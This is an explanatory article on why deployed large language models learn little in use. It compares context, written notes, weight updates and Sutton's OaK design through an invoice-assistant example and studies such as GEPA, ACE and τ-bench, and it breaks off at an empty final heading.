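# Continual learning in large language models: why they learn little in use, and the ways proposed to change that

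## How language models learn, and why they stop learning in use

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its abilities depend on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network influences another. Training sets these weights, and they normally stay fixed after release, no matter how many people use the model or how often they correct it.

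Such a model lacks continual learning, the ability to gain knowledge and skill from a stream of experience while keeping what it learned before. Researchers have worked on continual learning since the 1980s, mostly with far smaller networks, and it became central to the debate about LLMs in 2025. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that June, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in August that he had some evidence the problem was easier than it looks.

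Suppose a firm uses an LLM assistant to enter supplier invoices. On Monday the assistant books a freight charge together with the goods, and the accounts manager tells it to put freight on its own line unless the supplier quotes a delivered price. On Friday another invoice with a freight charge arrives. Whether the assistant enters it correctly depends on whether and where Monday's correction was saved.

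### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model works through an enormous body of text and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that actually follows probability *p*, its loss is −ln *p*, which is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Gradient descent, the learning algorithm, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. According to Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining gives a model grammar, facts and a fair grasp of bookkeeping, but it can't teach the model the firm's freight rule, because nobody ever published it.

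Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, but on different text. Developers collect requests with good responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token, which shifts the weights towards producing what a useful assistant would write. For invoices, the training data might be a few hundred scanned bills, each paired with the correct ledger entry.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempt at a problem instead of learning from example answers. A program then checks the outcome, such as whether the final number matches or the code passes its tests. The reward often reflects only whether the attempt was right or wrong, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more probable. For an invoice task, the reward would be 1 if the ledger entry matched the correct one and 0 if it did not, with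 no indication that freight was the problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, has the model attempt the same problem several times and scores each attempt against the group's average. Training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

RLVR is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on text it has just produced, while SFT on other people's answers is off-policy. This difference affects what happens to the model's older abilities. Wolfe, in *Continual Learning with RL for LLMs*, explains that SFT heavily penalizes a model for giving a near-zero probability to anything in the new data, which forces it to cover all of that data. Reinforcement learning only moves probability among answers that the model already tends to give.

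### Why the weights then stay fixed

Developers could continue training a model by gradient descent after release, but companies hold back for technical and commercial reasons. The oldest is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge when a network trains on something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in small networks in 1989. A network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so adjusting them to teach it about freight charges can disturb something unrelated.

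Updating a model is also expensive. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes the prevalence of fixed weights to the cost and complexity of continual updates. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, add that every update requires new evaluation and safety checks, which many organisations cannot afford. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, think these checks are a bigger expense than the computing. A released model has a benchmark report, a review by people who try to break it, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all of which refer to one exact file. Teaching the model a changed policy by any of the usual methods produces a different file, so that work has to start over. Liu and colleagues propose confining new knowledge to the rounding error of a compressed model so that the original file stays recoverable, but they do not claim that the old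 test results hold for the updated model.

Fixed weights also protect users from one another. Transformer's article points out that if every piece of feedback changed the model, hostile users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually weaken its original training. Gabe Goodhart, an IBM architect, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that customers expect what worked yesterday to work today, and that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different people.

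Some deployed models do keep training. Cursor, a code editor, includes a model that suggests the programmer's next edit, and Patel reports that this model learns from more than 400 million requests a day. But all those requests train it for the same objective, predicting which edits people accept. As of June 2026 he had seen no product that learned different things for different users, which is what the firm with the freight rule needs.

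### Where Monday's correction can go

The easiest place to put the manager's correction is the context, the text that a model can read while it produces an answer. The maximum size of this text is called the context window, and according to Transformer, several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens. As the model reads, it computes internal values for each token and uses them to write the next one, so the correction influences every later entry in the same session. One remark is often enough, and on Monday afternoon the assistant books freight correctly. Doing a task better because of examples or facts in the context, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. OpenAI demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020.

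On Friday the firm opens a new session. The context is empty and the weights have not changed since Monday, so the assistant makes the same mistake. The firm could keep Monday's session open all week, but a long session eventually fills the window, and the software replaces the older text with a summary. Patel (2025) describes working out an optimisation with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which later undid it because the summary had left out the reason for it. A summary of Monday's session might well keep "freight on its own line" but lose the exception for delivered prices.

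A notes file can carry information from one session to the next. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model ends a task by writing a few short memories, which go into the context of every later session, and longer documentation, which stays on disk until a session needs it. Tablan and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a memory system, built something close to the invoice case. After a failed task, the assistant receives the verified solution once and writes a single rule in the form WHEN–THEN. The firm's rule would be "WHEN an invoice lists freight and the supplier has not quoted a delivered price, THEN enter the freight separately." The model itself doesn't change, but it can search for the rule in a later session. On Friday, the assistant succeeds if Monday's note was accurate and if it searches for the note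 and applies the rule to the invoice. The note works by entering the context, so this is still in-context learning, with the notes stored between sessions.

People disagree about whether this counts as learning. When an interviewer in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* mentioned that assistants store memories and learn in context, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, answered, "Their weights never change." Transformer's article makes the same argument and compares a chatbot with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself.

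The correction can also go into the weights. Test-time fine-tuning, also known as test-time training, changes the weights during use, on the input or task at hand. The idea is older than LLMs. Gwern's *Dynamic evaluation* traces it to 2010 work by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues, whose network kept training on the text it was reading and predicted English better as a result. The firm would probably leave the original weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. Each client could have its own adapter, and the firm could remove it if it caused trouble.

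The choice of training data is less obvious. The simplest option is the transcript of Monday's session, but the model may learn to reproduce the transcript without learning to book freight. A person or the model itself could instead write a batch of practice invoices with correct entries. Training material that a model writes for its own fine-tuning is called a self-edit, and it sometimes includes the training settings.

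Another possibility is self-distillation, in which the same model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher has extra information in its context, such as the manager's correction, while the student sees only the invoice. Training pushes the student's predictions towards the teacher's. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use demonstrations as the extra information and let the student produce the text, which keeps the training on-policy. Other versions give the teacher the known answer or an error message (*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, 2026).

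If the training works, the assistant can book freight correctly on Friday even though the session starts with an empty context. But training can fail in ways a note would not. The assistant may start splitting off freight on delivered-price invoices too, because it learned the rule without the exception, or it may get worse at an unrelated job that nobody checks until month-end. A developer who wanted the assistant to choose its training material well would need an inner loop that updates the model on Monday's material and an outer loop that tests the updated model on something like Friday's invoice and rewards the choices that made the update useful.

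### Learning that lasts and learning that takes in a lot

Wolfe says a continual learner must do well on new tasks while staying about as good as before on earlier ones. Most experiments simplify this by training a model on a series of data sets, one after another, without returning to earlier ones. Researchers then compare the result with a model trained on all the data at once, which they treat as the upper limit. Real work is less orderly, and a manager's correction does not come labelled as a separate task.

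High-throughput learning is a separate requirement. It means learning much of the useful information in each stretch of experience, whereas RLVR uses only a final score. Monday's exchange included the freight rule and its exception, the facts that this supplier never quotes delivered prices and that the ledger rejects any line without a cost code, and the manager's evident irritation. A new employee would pick up most of this in passing, but an RLVR reward would indicate only that the entry was wrong. Sutton made the general point in Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*: "We don't just learn from the reward. We learn from all the data."

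A long context window, a large memory and many parallel copies are all different from the ability to learn in use. A model with a long context window can read a month of correspondence and still draw the wrong lesson from it. A large memory is only storage. *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, another LessWrong essay, credits present systems with superhuman memory in both their weights and their context, but finds no pathway from one to the other. Running many copies multiplies the experience without changing how much each copy learns from its share. If ten thousand assistants book invoices and none of them retains the correction, they will all repeat the freight mistake. Cursor receives 400 million requests a day, but on Patel's account the model has to learn the same thing from millions of people because gradient updates extract so little from each.

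In-context learning already gives LLMs some ability to learn from very few examples. If a manager states a new rule and its exception in one sentence, the assistant can follow both immediately. However, this learning is lost when the session ends, and learning that lasts still requires a great many examples.

### Patel's complaint, and the answers to it

Patel based his diagnosis on work for his own podcast. By June 2025 he had spent, by his estimate, more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs and objected that they did not improve with use. He wrote that "there's no way to give a model high level feedback" as one would an employee. Rewording the instructions produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in his human editors, who noticed small things and adjusted. He compared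 it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next, who must then play Charlie Parker without practice. Within a session, the models began to offer good paragraphs after he had rewritten several of their bad ones, but this improvement was lost when the session ended.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that the gap was a matter of degree. He argued that people at work also notice when something went well or badly and update on it, but that models are worse at judging their own results and need more examples. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast chores, but nobody had made it into an easy product to use. He may be right. The marks out of ten are for the models of mid-2025, and newer ones would likely score higher. But the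 problem in the invoice case does not depend on the model's quality, because the assistant won't have the correction on Friday unless somebody writes it down or trains the model on it.

In October 2025, Patel made a more technical version of the complaint in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He wrote that a true general intelligence must learn continuously from its environment "in a high throughput way", and that this "clearly doesn't exist with LLMs trained on RLVR".

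There are three main views of what to do about this. Sutton holds that LLMs are the wrong place to start, and that the field needs a different kind of system, one that learns continually from its own experience and has no separate training phase. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long contexts and well-written notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, with each new model inheriting the notes of the last. Patel thinks developers may be able to add weight updates to existing models, for instance by giving the model fine-tuning as a tool.

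## The case that a different kind of learner is needed

Richard Sutton starts by asking how an agent could tell that it has done well. In his interview with Patel, he describes experience as a continuing stream of sensation, action and reward. An agent does something, sees what follows, and changes its behaviour to get more reward. Everything it knows is a claim about this stream, such as what will happen if it takes a certain action. The agent can check these claims against what happens next and correct them for as long as it runs.

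Sutton argues that an LLM learns from what other people wrote rather than from its own experience. He accepts that it can predict what a person would say, but denies that it can predict what will happen. He also argues that it has no goal, because predicting a token changes nothing in the world. If an invoice assistant books freight incorrectly and nobody complains, nothing in the set-up marks the entry as a mistake. An agent that learns during normal operation needs some way to find out what was right as it works.

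Patel later wrote his own strongest version of Sutton's case, adding that companies use most of an LLM's computing to run it for users and that the model learns nothing from this. He argued that training is wasteful too, since it takes in the equivalent of tens of thousands of years of human experience. The wording is Patel's, but Sutton himself sees no need for a separate training phase. Sutton told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that nobody used to say "continual learning" because nobody had any other kind of learning in mind.

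Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue that a model can't be trained on everything beforehand. Under their big world hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents with minds just as complex. An agent must therefore approximate, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world it is in. The firm's freight rule belongs to one such part. This is a good argument for learning after release, but it leaves open whether that learning has to change the weights and whether an LLM could do it.

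### OaK and its transition model

Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, in 2026 to build the alternative. Sutton considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Their design, OaK (short for "options and knowledge"), extends an agent with four parts, which Sutton described to Patel. A policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, a perception component works out the current situation, and a transition model predicts what will follow each action.

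The value function learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning, a method that Sutton helped to invent. Write *V(s)* for the agent's estimate of future reward in situation *s*. After an action brings reward *r* and leads to situation *s′*, the agent computes the error

δ = *r* + γ*V(s′)* − *V(s)*

and changes *V(s)* by αδ. Here γ discounts later rewards and α is the step size, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Take a chess player who puts its chance of winning at 0.5, captures a piece and now puts it at 0.7. The game isn't over, so *r* is 0, and with γ at 1 the error is 0.2. That positive error reinforces the capture at once, many moves before anyone wins.

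Even so, one number per step gives little information to somebody learning a whole job, as Patel objected in the interview. Sutton's answer was the transition model, which learns from everything the agent observes. His Dyna architecture of 1990 was an early version, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes its cycle. After each real step, the agent updates its estimate of how good the action was and its model of which situation and reward follow which action. It then uses the model to simulate steps from situations it has visited before, and learns from them as if they were real.

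Suppose the invoice assistant worked this way, and the ledger rejected a line without a cost code. The transition model would learn from this one step that lines without a code are rejected, and the assistant could rehearse the fix before the next invoice arrived. Sutton's proposal therefore aims at high-throughput learning, though an agent would still have to notice the cost code among everything else on the screen.

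A model that only predicted the next second would be of little use for planning a week. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) lists five steps by which OaK is meant to find larger units by itself. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton illustrated the idea at MIT with a video of a baby among its toys. The baby notices a sound (a new feature) and wants to hear it again (a subproblem). It learns to shake the toy until the sound comes (an option, which is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop). It then learns what shaking the toy usually does and can use this to plan. Features built from earlier features would give the agent steadily more abstract things to want, predict and plan with.

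All parts of the agent keep learning, which brings back catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own step size, which the agent would also learn. Most weights would then barely move when a new example arrived, and old knowledge would survive. He pairs this with continual backprop, an algorithm he and colleagues published in *Nature*. Ordinary training starts from random weights and gradually reduces their variety, so a network can lose its ability to learn anything new. Continual backprop maintains that variety by regularly adding new units with random weights.

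None of this work has yet produced a working large-scale OaK agent. At MIT, Sutton attributed this mainly to the lack of reliable continual learning, and The Tech quotes him as saying "we don't have it yet". He also told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that the field has no example of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it, though he conceded that someone might produce a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Atari and board games, is an obvious one. Javed narrowed the claim to agents that discover their own abstractions. So nobody can yet compare OaK with an LLM on the same task, and the case for OaK rests on the argument that LLMs lack something they cannot acquire.

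Its supporters disagree about how much of the current approach to replace. David Silver, another former student of Sutton's, has a laboratory called Ineffable Intelligence that aims to build a system with no pretraining, according to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining, provided that the model goes on learning afterwards. But he doubts that anyone could apply Oak Lab's algorithms to an existing model, because the network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. He would use them to train a new foundation model from scratch. That model could start with human text, in which case the "different kind of learner" might be a language model with a different training algorithm.

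### Whether human data is the wrong place to start

Patel thinks Sutton draws too sharp a line between imitation and reinforcement learning. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, in which the model guesses a token and is rewarded according to how well it predicted the real one. A short calculation largely supports this. Suppose the model samples one token and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 otherwise. If the model gives the right token probability *p*, its expected reward is *p*, whose gradient is *p* times the gradient of ln *p*. Pretraining follows the gradient of ln *p*. For a single token, both methods therefore push the weights in the same direction, but reinforcement learning pushes more weakly by a factor of *p*. When *p* is one in a thousand, imitation learns a thousand times faster from the same example.

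The calculation does not resolve Sutton's main objection. In pretraining, the next token is the same whatever the model predicts, so the model never learns what its own actions lead to. Training text contains many consequences, such as the error message that followed a command, but they are consequences of what other people did. Patel answers that a model of people can still be a useful starting point for learning from real outcomes. Reinforcement learning has since trained LLMs to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and to write working applications, which it could not have done from random weights because every attempt would have failed.

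Sutton and Patel draw different lessons from DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, and it beat the best human players. AlphaZero started with only the rules and became even stronger. In the Patel interview, Sutton attributed the improvement to leaving out human knowledge. Patel later argued that the human games can't have done AlphaGo much harm, since it was superhuman too, and that with enough computing they merely stopped helping.

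Patel's argument is the stronger one in this exchange, but Go is weak evidence in the larger dispute. Both programs knew the rules and could simulate any move exactly, so neither had to learn a transition model, which is the part of OaK that matters most for a messy job. AlphaZero showed that a program can learn without human examples when it has a perfect simulator and a clear winner. Both programs also trained in a separate phase and then played their matches with fixed weights, so neither was a continual learner in the sense at issue here.

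Sutton told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends", but that in practice researchers who were fond of human knowledge ended up neglecting learning. This is a claim about researchers, not a claim that prior knowledge must do harm, and in the Patel interview he called his explanation for their behavior speculation. Loss of plasticity, the problem that continual backprop addresses, might give the objection to starting from human data a technical basis if long pretraining left a network less able to learn later. One could test this by giving a pretrained agent and a fresh one the same algorithm and the same long stream of experience. Sutton would be right if the fresh agent eventually overtook the pretrained one, and the objection would be much weaker if it never did.

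Sutton and Patel also disagree about whether LLMs have a world model. Sutton says an LLM is never surprised, meaning that unexpected events don't change it. This is hard to defend within one session. An assistant that sees the ledger reject a line can add the cost code on its next try, and Patel pointed to models that abandon a failing approach halfway through a maths problem. Across sessions, Sutton is right that such events leave the weights unchanged. The remaining question is how long the changes last and how deep they go, which is also the subject of the most detailed argument on Sutton's side.

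### Imitating a learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, argued for a different kind of learner in a 2026 LessWrong essay, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He imagines a deep Q network, a neural network that learns a video game by TD learning. It starts playing Breakout with random weights and improves over a million iterations. A transformer, the type of network that LLMs use, learns to predict the moves from this whole history. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and both networks play another ten million moves. The deep Q network can keep improving and find strategies it had not used before, but Byrnes predicts that the transformer will not.

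Byrnes points out that the deep Q network gets better because an algorithm keeps changing its weights, and each change builds on the ones before. The imitator is trained only on the resulting moves. To continue as its teacher would, it must work out what millions of further weight changes would do, and because its own weights are fixed, it can do this only with its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to learn where millions of such steps lead is to carry them out, and a program that does that is running the learning algorithm itself. Human writing is likewise the output of people who were learning all their lives, and on this view a model trained on it picks up what they had learned but not their way of learning.

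The first part of this is true by construction. The rest depends on whether a network with fixed weights can carry out a long learning process in its activations, which is an empirical question. Byrnes extends his claim beyond imitation learning to RLVR and any other training that ends with fixed weights, so the large amount of reinforcement learning in present models doesn't answer his claim.

Commenters offered experiments as counterexamples, including work on algorithm distillation, in which transformers ("students") train on the recorded learning histories of other agents ("teachers") and then seem to improve at new tasks with no weight changes. Byrnes replied that these papers confuse learning a skill from the teacher with learning how to learn. He proposed ending the recorded history well before the teacher reaches its best play, then checking whether the student improves beyond anything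 it was shown. One commenter pointed to a graph in which a student outperformed its teacher, but later conceded that the student had probably trained on later, better play than the graph showed. He still thought that some newer systems adapt to tasks quite unlike their training, and he may be right, though the one he favoured did not beat ordinary reinforcement learning agents.

Another commenter built a small recurrent network that imitated a standard method for choosing among slot machines. It trained on runs of 50 steps and kept learning correctly up to step 100. This refutes the essay's title taken literally, but the slot-machine method only has to keep a count and an average for each machine, which a network can easily hold in its activations. A network imitating deep Q-learning would have to hold all the weights of a deep Q network. Byrnes accepts that a network with an enormous internal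 memory could do even this in principle, but doubts that anyone could train it or run it in practice. A student that passed his check on a task as rich as Breakout would be strong evidence against his view.

### A century in a sealed box

The larger thought experiment is about what is often called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase for future AI. If a country of human geniuses were sealed in a box for a hundred years, they would probably come out with whole new sciences. Humanity did something similar when it invented language, mathematics and a world economy with no outside teacher. LLMs sealed in the box for an equivalent time would have very long contexts and could write as many notes as they liked, but their weights would stay fixed and nobody outside would intervene. Byrnes predicts that they would found no new sciences. Over a single minute, he thinks they might match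 the humans, who can't learn much in a minute either.

Some replies change the experiment. One commenter objected that people need data too, and that babies in a sealed box would not even learn to speak. That is true, but the experiment compares educated adults with trained models, and both have the same library. Another suggested that the learner is really the succession of models, since ChatGPT as a product has learned from its failures over the years. It has, but with the help of developers who retrained it, and the experiment excludes them. If the models in the box could fine-tune themselves, Byrnes would call that real continual learning. He doubts that a closed group of LLMs could get useful new concepts into its own weights, but that is a separate prediction, which his argument about imitation does not support.

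Nobody can run the experiment for a century, so Byrnes proposes a smaller one. Researchers would train an LLM on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, put several linear algebra textbooks in its context, and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer. Byrnes strongly expects the model to fail. Eigenvectors make sense only to a reader who understands matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and it has to build up all of these ideas within those layers, starting again for every token it writes. A student who spends months on the same books changes as she reads, so by the end the early chapters are easy and she can concentrate on the later ones.

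The most substantial objection is that a model can also write. When it writes a token and reads it back, the result of its last layer becomes available to its first, so the number of layers doesn't limit the length of its reasoning. A model might write an explanation of matrices suited to the way it reads, then build on that explanation to understand the next idea. Byrnes answers that the explanation is just another page of textbook, which the model must still understand from scratch each time. His opponent admits that current models are bad at this, but thinks reinforcement learning could teach them to write explanations that work.

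The opponent is right in principle, as Byrnes grants, because a model that can write notes to itself can carry out a computation of any length. Byrnes claims that a model with fixed weights could never use a new field quickly, whatever text it was given, but he has no proof. A fair version of the linear algebra test would need a second copy of the same model, fine-tuned on the same textbooks. If both copies failed, the cause would be the model or the textbooks. If only the fine-tuned copy succeeded, the result would support his claim. If the copy with fixed weights did equally well, the result would seriously undermine his central premise. Removing linear algebra from the training text would be difficult, since matrices appear throughout physics, statistics and programming, and nobody had run the test when he wrote.

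Byrnes's argument is harder to test against what models can already do. A commenter remarked that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have ruled out a transformer doing eight hours of a programmer's work, which involves navigating unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that a model that has read some two billion lines of code, which would take a person about a century of reading day and night, learns nothing in doing this work and only recombines what it knows. He may be right, but if every success is afterwards counted as recombination, the theory risks explaining any result. It needs a test like the linear algebra one, which specifies in advance which concepts are new.

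The distinction also limits what the argument implies for ordinary work. The manager's freight rule contains no new concept, since the assistant already knows what freight and delivered prices are. It only has to learn which of two familiar practices this firm follows, so even on Byrnes's view a note might be enough. The same may be true of much AI research, as his main opponent suggested, because the relevant mathematics and programming are already in the weights. Byrnes's argument is stronger for something like a large private codebase, where hundreds of unfamiliar parts depend on one another and no public text describes them. He expects a model with fixed weights to do badly there, however good its notes become.

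## The case that context and written notes are enough

If a note can record the freight rule, notes may be able to record most of what people learn in a job. The LessWrong essay *Prosaic Continual Learning: When Memories Get Good* makes this claim, and states with fair confidence that the approach needs no theoretical breakthrough.

The author separates two kinds of "learning on the job" that are often treated as one, getting the right information and becoming more capable in general. Notes can supply information such as where the files are, which language the company writes in and why last week's attempt failed. For general capability, the author relies on the next model, which arrives within months. A model that answers a company's phones would leave its notes to a successor that understands them better and can shorten them. The author adds that if the gap between releases shrank from 50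 days to an hour, the result would be the same as continual learning. That is fair, but the developer would then be updating the model's weights every hour.

Notes also have practical advantages. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, point out that people can read a context and that several models can share it. A firm can delete a rule it finds to be wrong, and its private data need not enter anyone's training run. When a better model comes out, the firm can load the same notes into it, whereas a firm that had trained an adapter would have to train a new one.

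Amodei makes a more cautious version of the case. In an interview that premiered on 30 July 2025, according to the transcript by The Singju Post (2025), he said that continual learning may be easier than it looks. Transformer dated the remark to August. He asked his interviewer to imagine ten million Nobel-winning biologists who could never read a new textbook, and argued that they would still make many breakthroughs. He also said that nothing in principle prevents a context of 100 million words, about what a person hears in a lifetime. But he mentioned methods that update the weights as well, so he was not relying on context alone.

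In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that broad training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" for the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he expected them to provide at least a large fraction of it. He described in-context learning as a little weaker and shorter-lived than the learning people do at work, though a million tokens would take a person days or weeks to read. His best example was programming, where a new engineer may need six months to understand a codebase that the model reads into its context. He said that unfamiliarity with the code was not among the top complaints he saw about Claude Code.

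Patel answered that programming is unusual because the codebase records most of what a programmer needs to know. Amodei took this as support for his view, since it means that everything the engineer learned in six months was available as text. Both are right about code, and the exchange suggests that notes should work best in jobs where the knowledge is already written down or somebody can write it down. Amodei has a commercial interest in the present design being sufficient, but Anthropic is also working on models that learn on the job, and he saw a good chance of success within a year or two.

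### Turning experience into text

The simplest way to use past experience is to replay it. The software saves each attempt with its outcome and pastes them into the context before the next task. Zhang and colleagues use a version of this as a baseline, giving the model as many training examples as fit in its context window. The invoice assistant would see a stack of old invoices with the correct entries. No detail is lost to summarizing, but the model has to work out the freight rule again each time, and it will miss the exception if the stack has no delivered-price invoice.

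Retrieval reduces how much the model has to read. The software keeps the records outside the context, compares each one with a query and brings in the best matches. Some systems match words, giving rare words more weight, and others compare numerical representations of meaning. In the memory system that Tablan and colleagues sell, every note also carries a question that a future assistant might ask during a task, and the search mainly compares the query with that question. Assistants report whether a note was useful, and their reports affect its later ranking.

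Prompt evolution improves the model's standing instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *GEPA* that a reinforcement learning reward reduces a compiler's detailed error message to a 0. Their method, GEPA, keeps the message. It runs a prompt on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any comments from the grader. A language model reads this record, works out which instructions caused the failures and writes a new version of the prompt. If the new version does better on the same few tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool of prompts and scores it on a separate set of validation tasks.

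Always revising the prompt with the best average could leave the search stuck, so GEPA finds the best prompts for each validation task separately. It drops any prompt that another beats on some tasks and matches on the rest, then picks from the remainder at random, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. A prompt that handles freight well and credit notes badly can stay in the pool alongside one with the opposite strengths, and later versions can build on either. In one experiment, a one-line prompt for a search step grew to about a page, with advice such as searching for the wider region when the first document covers only a small parish. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA achieved better average results than GRPO with far fewer attempts.

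Repeated rewriting can also destroy notes, a failure Zhang and colleagues call context collapse. They watched a model maintain a memory for AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps such as email. After 60 steps the memory held 18,282 tokens and the model's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote the memory as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached with no memory.

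Their method, ACE, prevents this by never asking a model to rewrite the whole memory. It keeps a playbook of short items, each with an identifier and counters for how often it helped or harmed. A Generator attempts the task and marks which items were useful or misleading. A Reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and a Curator turns these into a few new or amended items, which ordinary software merges into the playbook. Another step removes near-duplicates. The same model can play all three roles. Monday's correction would add an item about freight and leave the rest unchanged. The exception could still be lost if the Reflector overlooked it, but not through a careless rewrite of the whole memory.

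### Learning from corrections

Tablan and colleagues tested whether notes improve an assistant's work on the banking tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents. The assistant talks to a simulated customer, looks up the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents and acts on an account. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Each of the 97 tasks ran four times. One group of assistants had no memory. A second wrote notes after learning only whether it had succeeded, and a third wrote notes after also seeing the verified solution to each task it failed. All of them could search the policy documents, so any improvement had to come from the notes. In a further experiment, two models each read the notes that the other had written from corrections.

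| Model and source of notes | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, none | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large, own notes from verdicts | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large, own notes from corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral Large, Claude's notes | 28.9% | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, none | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, own notes from corrections | 39.7% | 62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral's notes | 31.4% | 46 |

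The improvement came between rounds, which is what we would expect if the notes caused it. With corrections, Claude solved 26 tasks in the first round and 48 in the fourth, while the version without memory solved about the same number each round. The transfer results suggest that a new model can use an old one's notes, which matters for the essay's argument. Mistral even did better with Claude's notes than with its own.

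One objection is that the notes simply stored the answers to tasks the assistant was about to see again. Tablan and colleagues reply that the simulated customer behaves differently each time, and that the assistant has to recognise that a rule applies. But they also report that first-round success was about the same as without memory. Every task ran once before any ran twice, so later tasks in that round had access to notes from most of the earlier ones. They attribute the lack of improvement to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. The assistants therefore learned to handle situations that recurred, but there is no sign that they got better at banking in general.

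Claude also failed about half the tasks in the fourth round, even though it had received the verified solution after every earlier failure. Part of the reason must be that the tasks are hard, since the best published models score only about 40% even when the benchmark puts the relevant documents directly into the prompt. The feedback was always accurate, which a real accounts department can't guarantee. Each condition was also run only once.

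### Practising the use of notes

The essay argues that memory has worked poorly so far because notes are hard to write. The model must work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, and then guess how that copy will react to the note. Reading notes is hard too. The essay reports that one model, Kimi K2.5, kept bringing up a note about apples when it was irrelevant.

The proposed remedy is to reward models for writing helpful notes. After a task, the model would write its notes, and fresh copies would use them on further tasks. The author suggests that about 89% of these tasks be similar to the original, 10% unrelated and 1% exact repeats. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. The reward would combine all the scores and subtract a little for long notes. The author had not tried this, and the length penalty might push models towards the terse notes that Zhang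 and colleagues warn about.

*AUTOMEM* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea with a different experiment. An agent built on the open model Qwen2.5-32B plays three long computer games and can read, search and write files as well as move. Claude Opus 4.6 reads complete records of the agent's games, looks for mistakes in how the agent used memory, and revises the agent's code, prompts and file formats. Each revision stays only if the agent then plays better. In NetHack, a dungeon game, the agent kept adding the same map squares to a file, so the revised code replaced a square's old entry whenever the agent saw that square again.

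These revisions raised the agent's progress from 25.0% to 47.3% in Crafter, from 7.5% to 27.5% in MiniHack and from 0.42% to 1.57% in NetHack, without changing its weights. The agent wrote at least two-thirds fewer duplicate notes, and fewer of its searches returned nothing. In Crafter and MiniHack it came close to the published scores of Claude Opus 4.5, which played without these files and has since been overtaken by newer models. Better memory doesn't explain the entire gain, because the revisions also added a strategy guide for NetHack and files that automatically tracked the agent's inventory. The weaker model therefore received some help with the game from a much stronger one.

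Wu and colleagues then trained a LoRA adapter on the agent's own good memory decisions and used it in a separate copy that handled only the files. This copy searched more often before writing, and progress rose to 51.4%, 30.0% and 1.85%. The gains from this training are small relative to the standard errors of 3.8, 7.3 and 0.44 points. The training changed weights, but only before deployment, so it is consistent with the claim that weights can stay fixed during use. The experiment doesn't test whether memory lasts from one game to the next, because the files start empty in every game.

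### What it costs to remember in context

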